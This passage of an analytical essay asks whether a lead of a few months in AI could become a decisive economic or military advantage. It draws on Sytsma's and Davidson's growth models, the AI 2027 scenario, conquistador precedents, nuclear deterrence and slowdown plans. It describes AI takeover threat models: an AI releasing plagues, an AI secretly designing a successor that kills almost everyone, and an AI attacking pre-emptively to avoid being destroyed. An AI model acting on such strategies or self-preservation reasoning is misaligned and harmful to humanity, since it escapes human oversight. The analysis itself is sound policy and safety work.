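Sytsma drew each parameter independently, with every value in its range equally likely. The range for λ was −0.30 to 0.50, and technology is self-reinforcing when λ is above zero. Five-eighths of the range is above zero, so Sytsma's choice of range made technology self-reinforcing in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Roughly three-quarters of these runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. If the upper bound had been 0.1, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and the overall share of runs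 with 100-fold gaps would probably have fallen by more than half.

Between 40% and 60% of runs reached this mark, and the summary version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* infers from this that decisive outcomes don't need exceptional assumptions. But that share depends heavily on the upper bound, which no historical precedent supports.

Sytsma built the bound of 0.5 from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automation might make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma chose a speed-up of four, which gives the leader an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year over a follower without automated research. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives after knowledge spreads to the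 follower:

4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. A speed-up of three would have given 0.35, and a speed-up of six almost 0.9. If only a twentieth of the advantage survived instead of a quarter, the bound would have been about 0.1.

This calculation also doesn't match the way the model uses λ. In the calculation, when only the leader's research is automated, the leader pulls away at about 0.5 a year whatever the present gap. The model instead multiplies λ by the gap. The two agree only at a gap of 1, when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the leader's technology is 20 times as good, a λ of 0.5 makes the gap grow three times as fast as the calculation supports. The model therefore exaggerates how quickly a large lead grows. Extreme gaps remain possible, however, because a leader that pulled away at a steady 0.5 a year would still be about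 150 times ahead after ten years.

Even at a λ of −0.30, the fastest catch-up Sytsma allows, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based the range for λ on studies of how quickly the results of research lose their value, typically about 15% a year. AI followers have been faster. Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average, so at their usual pace they would have closed the whole gap in about seven months if American progress had stopped. AI models may spread more easily than a whole economy's know-how, but to the extent that the two spread alike, more leads would fade than in Sytsma's runs.

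### An economy that doesn't need workers

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task, so a shortage of human workers cannot hold the leader back. It assumes that a unit of AI is between one and 16 times as productive as a person. Sytsma explains the top figure as an AI that works around the clock, about four times the hours in a 40-hour week, and is up to four times as efficient as a person.

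In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for people. A lead can still become decisive, but while people do an important part of the work, extra AI adds less to output and the feedback through deployment is weaker. An economy whose AI had automated software research but could not yet run a hospital or a shipyard would therefore fall well short of the one in the simulations. The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and leaves out alliances and third countries.

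### Can one country outgrow all the others?

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. If each country's growth depends on its own size, the largest will grow fastest.

Take two countries on the same growth path, one of which has 60% of their combined output. If both grow at a steady 3% a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind, and the larger one's share remains 60% for ever. Now suppose that both are on a hyperbolic curve with B equal to 1, that the leader has 30 years left before the curve becomes infinite, and that the follower is always 15 years behind:

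| Years from now | Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's share if growth is exponential | Leader's share if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 7.5 years | 60% | 67% |
| 25 | 2.5 years | 60% | 80% |
| 29 | 6 months | 60% | 94% |
| 29.85 | 4 weeks | 60% | 99% |

The lag never changes, but 15 years contain more and more doublings.

The lag in this example is in economic size, and it is far longer than the lags between AI developers. If the follower's economy were only three months behind on the same curve, the leader's share would not reach two-thirds until three months before the end, or 99% until the last day. By this argument, a lead of a few months in AI therefore can't have much effect unless it first makes the country's economy much larger than its rivals'.

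A lasting lead is even harder to get if the other countries trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so together they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. A similar rise in the ratio between the United States and everyone else, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give it over 70%. But Britain's rise took 400 years, and even 100 times faster, a similar rise would take four years. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output, so together they could outgrow the rest.

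No country makes everything its economy needs. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose output doubled every year would need 19 months to recover, and one whose output doubled every week would need 11 days. A faster-growing country therefore loses less time by breaking with its trading partners.

He considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories, such as those in Germany, build robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax their output and engineers could study them.

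A short lead could also give suppliers bargaining power over the leader. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson gave the example of the chip-equipment maker ASML, which could wait six months and work with the follower if the leading AI company offered it a poor deal. Kokotajlo answered that an AI company with superintelligence could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson thought ASML kept its most valuable knowledge in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection, and that building rival machines from its suppliers' parts would take months. That delay could use up most of the lead.

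Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would.

Even then, the followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, a leader with 90% of output would get 90% of the resources. Its share would grow only if being first let it claim more than that.

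### Could a company do it alone?

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse deals that gave away its technology. But it would start with almost none of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion, and would have to overtake everyone else before a rival built equally good AI. Its own government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

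Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and then has nine months left. If this capital can build copies of itself once a month, it doubles nine times and reaches $512 trillion. He had estimated that, soon after AGI arrives, such capital would take about a year to double. He later decided that the company would more likely start from the end of a software intelligence explosion, with much better AI. This made monthly doublings more believable, but he would still bet against the company. With three months left instead of nine, the capital would have to double every ten days to reach the same total.

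## Could a leader use the advantage before rivals catch up?

An AI developer or country with a three-month lead has about three months to turn it into lasting dominance. Breaking into a rival's computers may take hours, but building an army of robots requires factories, and winning over a government requires officials who are willing to listen.

### How large an advantage is enough?

Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could take over the world if just one of its offensive abilities could overcome the defences against it, even if the AI were not far ahead in general. In his example, an AI is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then rebuilds using drone factories it bought legally and buildings people have abandoned.

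Sotala thinks a small edge might be enough because attack is often easier than defence. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. But Schneier also observes that society usually wins in the end, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down. Sotala's argument therefore depends on AI making much more destructive attacks possible before it improves defences.

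The advantage an attacker needs also depends on what it wants. An AI that doesn't care whether people survive can use cruder weapons than one that wants them alive. A government that wants to rule a rival's cities and protect its own would need a larger advantage than the AI in Sotala's example. A company would also have to deal with its own government first.

The attacker must also be able to survive the results of its attack. An AI that runs on electricity from power stations staffed by people would lose its power supply if it destroyed their society, unless it could run the stations itself. One of Sotala's readers noted that this dependence protects people less as they automate their infrastructure. In a continuous takeoff, much of that automation may come before the most powerful AI, so an attack that an AI couldn't survive at the start could become feasible later.

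### Which steps are quick?

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, gives unusually specific guesses about how long each step would take. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two or three months behind at the critical point. If OpenBrain keeps racing, superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every mental task) arrives in December 2027.

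| Step | Time in the scenario | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a rival's AI model | Under two hours, after years of infiltration | Access to the company's servers |
| Improving AI software | A year of normal progress every week by September 2027 | Chips for experiments |
| Becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials | A few months | How quickly people come to rely on AI |
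| Producing a million robots a month | About a year after superintelligence | Factories and equipment |
| Taking complete control of the world | About two and a half years after superintelligence | Robots, weapons and the AI's own caution |

A three-month lead is long enough for the theft and a great deal of research. It might be long enough to win the officials' trust, but it is much too short for the robots.

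In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best AI in September 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they supply the labour of 15 million researchers, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all their ideas.

Hacking is quick only if the attacker can reach the target. In the scenario, the United States retaliates for the theft of an AI model with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but the attacks do little immediate damage. China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. To reach such a site, an attacker might have to tamper with chips before they arrive, recruit an employee or cut the power, all of which take longer than writing malicious software.

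### Small groups that conquered empires

Kokotajlo's best evidence that a modest advantage can be enough comes from the sixteenth century. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* adds Afonso de Albuquerque to the two conquistadors he had already cited. In 1506 Afonso helped the king of Portugal plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. His ships, armour and cannons were somewhat better than his enemies', but in several battles the enemy had more guns.

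One reader objected that disease, more than technology or strategy, explained the Spanish conquests in the Americas. The reader noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that small groups might succeed only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's case is a good answer to the objection because plague and civil war played no part in it, but it is a weaker example of a takeover, since he wanted ports and not whole empires.

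Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before. Cortés landed with about 500 men, but by the final assault on the Aztec capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might likewise advise one group of people in a conflict with another and end up ruling both.

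This makes it more plausible that a company or an AI could gain power without an army of its own. But Cortés's conquest took about two years and Afonso's seven, and the Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Their advantages lasted that long because their opponents could not quickly acquire the same ships, weapons and experience. A leader with a three-month lead would have much less time, because its rivals would reach its current capabilities in about three months. An AI could negotiate with thousands of potential allies at once, but each of them would still need time to decide whom to trust.

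### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country that wanted to dominate Russia or China would have to overcome their nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that nuclear deterrence would limit what even a large lead in AI could achieve. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one.

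Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues its leaders care about most. For a three-month lead to make one economy 15 times as large as another, output would have to double every 23 days. If Winter-Levy is right, even that large an advantage would not be enough to force a nuclear power to surrender.

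An attacker could try to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications the opponent's leaders need to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. AI might help with all of these, but submarines are a particularly hard target. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works in seawater, and submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another.

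Each submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. If an opponent has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker independently has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60%. To raise it to 95%, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5% against each submarine.

Missile launchers that move by road are easier targets for AI, because finding them mostly means recognising patterns in satellite images and other data. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys or move the launchers faster. A country can protect its deterrent in these ways without AI as good as the attacker's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider an attack on communications more plausible, though a state can't test such an attack on the real target.

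The same is true of a first strike as a whole. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because an AI system had reported that it had located all the enemy's weapons. Lalwani doubted that a president would be confident enough to act on such a report. It would be especially hard to rule out that the opponent had fooled the system with a countermeasure nobody had thought of.

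Winter-Levy conceded that AI might invent methods people can't foresee, and that a fast takeoff could create periods of danger if AI progress outpaced other states' ability to adapt. Rivals would see a network of sensors across the ocean and have time to respond, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analysed data it already collected. Even then, he expected armed forces to need much longer than the AI developers to test the new systems and change their plans.

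This is a strong argument against a quick military victory over a nuclear power, but it doesn't rule out other ways of using the lead. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. A leader could also gain influence over a nuclear power without having to find its submarines, if that country's officials gradually came to depend on an AI adviser. Nuclear threats are most credible when a state's territory or government is in obvious danger, and these officials may never see a moment that calls for one.

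### Would the rivals wait?

A follower that expects to be at the leader's mercy soon has a reason to act while it still can. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which everyone knows the United States will have superintelligence three months before China. China might then consider attacking American data centres, or the danger might lead both countries to make a deal.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Because a data centre is much easier to damage than to replace, a follower could in principle stop a leader whose AI it could not match.

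However, the follower would have to discover the danger, agree on a response and carry it out before the lead ran out. If the leader kept its best models in-house, a rival three months behind might learn of a breakthrough too late. Cyberattacks might fail against an isolated site, as they do in *AI 2027*, and bombing the site could start a war.

Sabotage can end a lead, but the leader can also use it to lengthen one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow Chinese progress by 25% in December 2027 and 40% two months later. Fear of sabotage may also start a conflict that neither side wanted. Similarly, Sotala writes that an AI that expects people to destroy it might attack before it is sure it can survive on its own.

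### How AI 2027 uses a lead of two months

DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain in the scenario partly because China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind. AI makes DeepCent's research ten times as fast as it would be without AI, and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. If both kept up those speeds for a month, OpenBrain's lead would grow by 15 months of progress at the pace without AI, which DeepCent would need six weeks to make up.

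In September, researchers at OpenBrain find evidence that their newest AI is working against them. Their memo leaks to the press in October, and a new committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI. The scenario then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November, OpenBrain is three months ahead. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. The AI becomes an indispensable adviser to politicians and generals, and both countries build robot factories and weapons. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which the AIs have secretly designed to serve their own goals. In 2030, the successor kills almost everyone.

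In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain replaces its AI with one whose reasoning people can read, but which speeds up research only 20-fold instead of 70-fold. It doesn't have a trustworthy model as capable as the one it had in October until January 2028. This takes about three months, which is longer than its lead, and DeepCent catches up by December.

OpenBrain regains the lead because the president effectively shuts down the AI projects of five other American companies and gives OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. According to *AI 2027*'s summary, the United States makes a favourable deal with the Chinese AI, which is also superintelligent but weaker and untrustworthy.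 The Chinese AI cooperates in return for resources in deep space.

The United States doesn't conquer China with its head start in either ending. In the race ending, its three-month lead is too short to build a decisive arsenal before China builds one too. In the slowdown ending, its advantage comes mostly from computing power. Only OpenBrain's AI, in the race ending, turns a short lead into control of a government, and it does so by giving advice. Yet the summary claims that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, leaving the others to choose between war, a deal and effective surrender.

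Some of the scenario's steps look too quick. In it, the United States starts converting car factories in February 2028, and they produce a million robots a month by the middle of the year. The scenario acknowledges that this would be faster than any such conversion in history, but argues that superintelligent managers could direct every worker and supplier at once. By comparison, Russia needed about five years to make two million rifles in the 1890s. The merger of the American projects also depends on the other companies' leaders cooperating instead of going to court. Winter-Levy's point about slow institutions also applies to the army, which would have to hand over important decisions to AI within months.

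The gaps between developers in *AI 2027* also differ from those measured in 2026. The scenario puts the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain at the start, and China's DeepCent closer than that after the theft. The measured gaps are smaller among American companies and larger between them and China, so a real American leader might have more time than OpenBrain to respond to China but less to respond to its American competitors.

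Another criticism is that AI is still poor at coming up with original research ideas. When Lawfare interviewed Kokotajlo in August 2026, the host mentioned work by Sayash Kapoor and others suggesting this. Kokotajlo replied that AI does not gain this ability in the scenario until mid-2027. He doesn't regard the scenario's dates as firm, and now thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will arrive by about 2028. A delay would not by itself shorten the lead or speed up the factories.

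### Slowing down to make AI safe

A leader could instead spend its lead on checking and improving its systems before making them more powerful. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China, so the United States could slow down by only a few months if it wanted to stay ahead. He said the researcher Richard Ngo objects to treating this as a race at all, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo thought Ngo might be right, but had used the idea of a race because policymakers in Washington already did.

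If a leader stops completely, a follower L months behind at full speed will catch up in L months. If the leader also slows the follower by a fraction s, through export controls or sabotage, it can pause for

L/(1 − s)

months before the follower draws level. With a six-month lead, slowing the follower by 25% allows a pause of eight months, and slowing it by 40% allows ten. A leader that wanted to keep two months of its lead could pause for a little under seven months in the second case. The pause can last longer if the follower depends on copying the leader.

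How much researchers can achieve in a six-month pause depends on when it happens. Late in a takeoff, AI could do much of the safety research, so each month might produce as much as years of earlier work. But people would have to check results from systems they weren't sure they could trust. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at first has only about ten experienced specialists in making superhuman AI safe, and they can't trust their AI to tell good solutions from ones that only look good. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts, and then hundreds.

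A company has less time to use a lead than a country does, because an American competitor would probably overtake it long before China caught up. A government could prevent this by making all its companies slow down together. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate as well. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who need not reduce its lead much. Coordination would let the companies slow down without falling behind one another, but China would still gain on them unless it slowed down too.

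The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tries to remove this limit with an agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the two governments delay it until 2040. In the interview, Kokotajlo described this as one of five options:

| Plan | What the United States does | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | There is no deliberate delay |
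| C | Slows down alone | Its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back | Its lead and how far it can slow China |
| A | Agrees with China to proceed slowly, with checks on both | How long the agreement holds |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down | How long the agreement holds |

Kokotajlo recommends Plan A but gave it only an 18% chance in August, up from 15% before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on joint regulation with China, because American analysts would otherwise insist that China would keep going if the United States slowed down alone.

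Under the plan, new AI chips would go to data centres with inspectors from several countries, and developers would have to publish their research and how they trained each model. These rules would make cheating harder to hide. They are also designed to help other companies and countries catch up, so that no single government or company controls all the best AI. A leader would have to give up its advantage, which may be the hardest part of the plan for the United States to accept.

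According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, output under Plan A would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work.

If the agreement broke down, it could also make the race that followed more dangerous. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. If the world built enough chips during the agreement for that hundredfold increase, the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take five weeks instead of a year. A lead of a few weeks could then matter as much as a lead of many months would have before.

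Under the proposal, the new data centres would therefore have kill switches that either country could use. Kokotajlo suggested that if a government didn't trust the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then easily seize the other's data centres in a conflict, but the owners would probably destroy their chips first. Both sides would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the agreement, and would have less reason to bomb each other's data centres at home.
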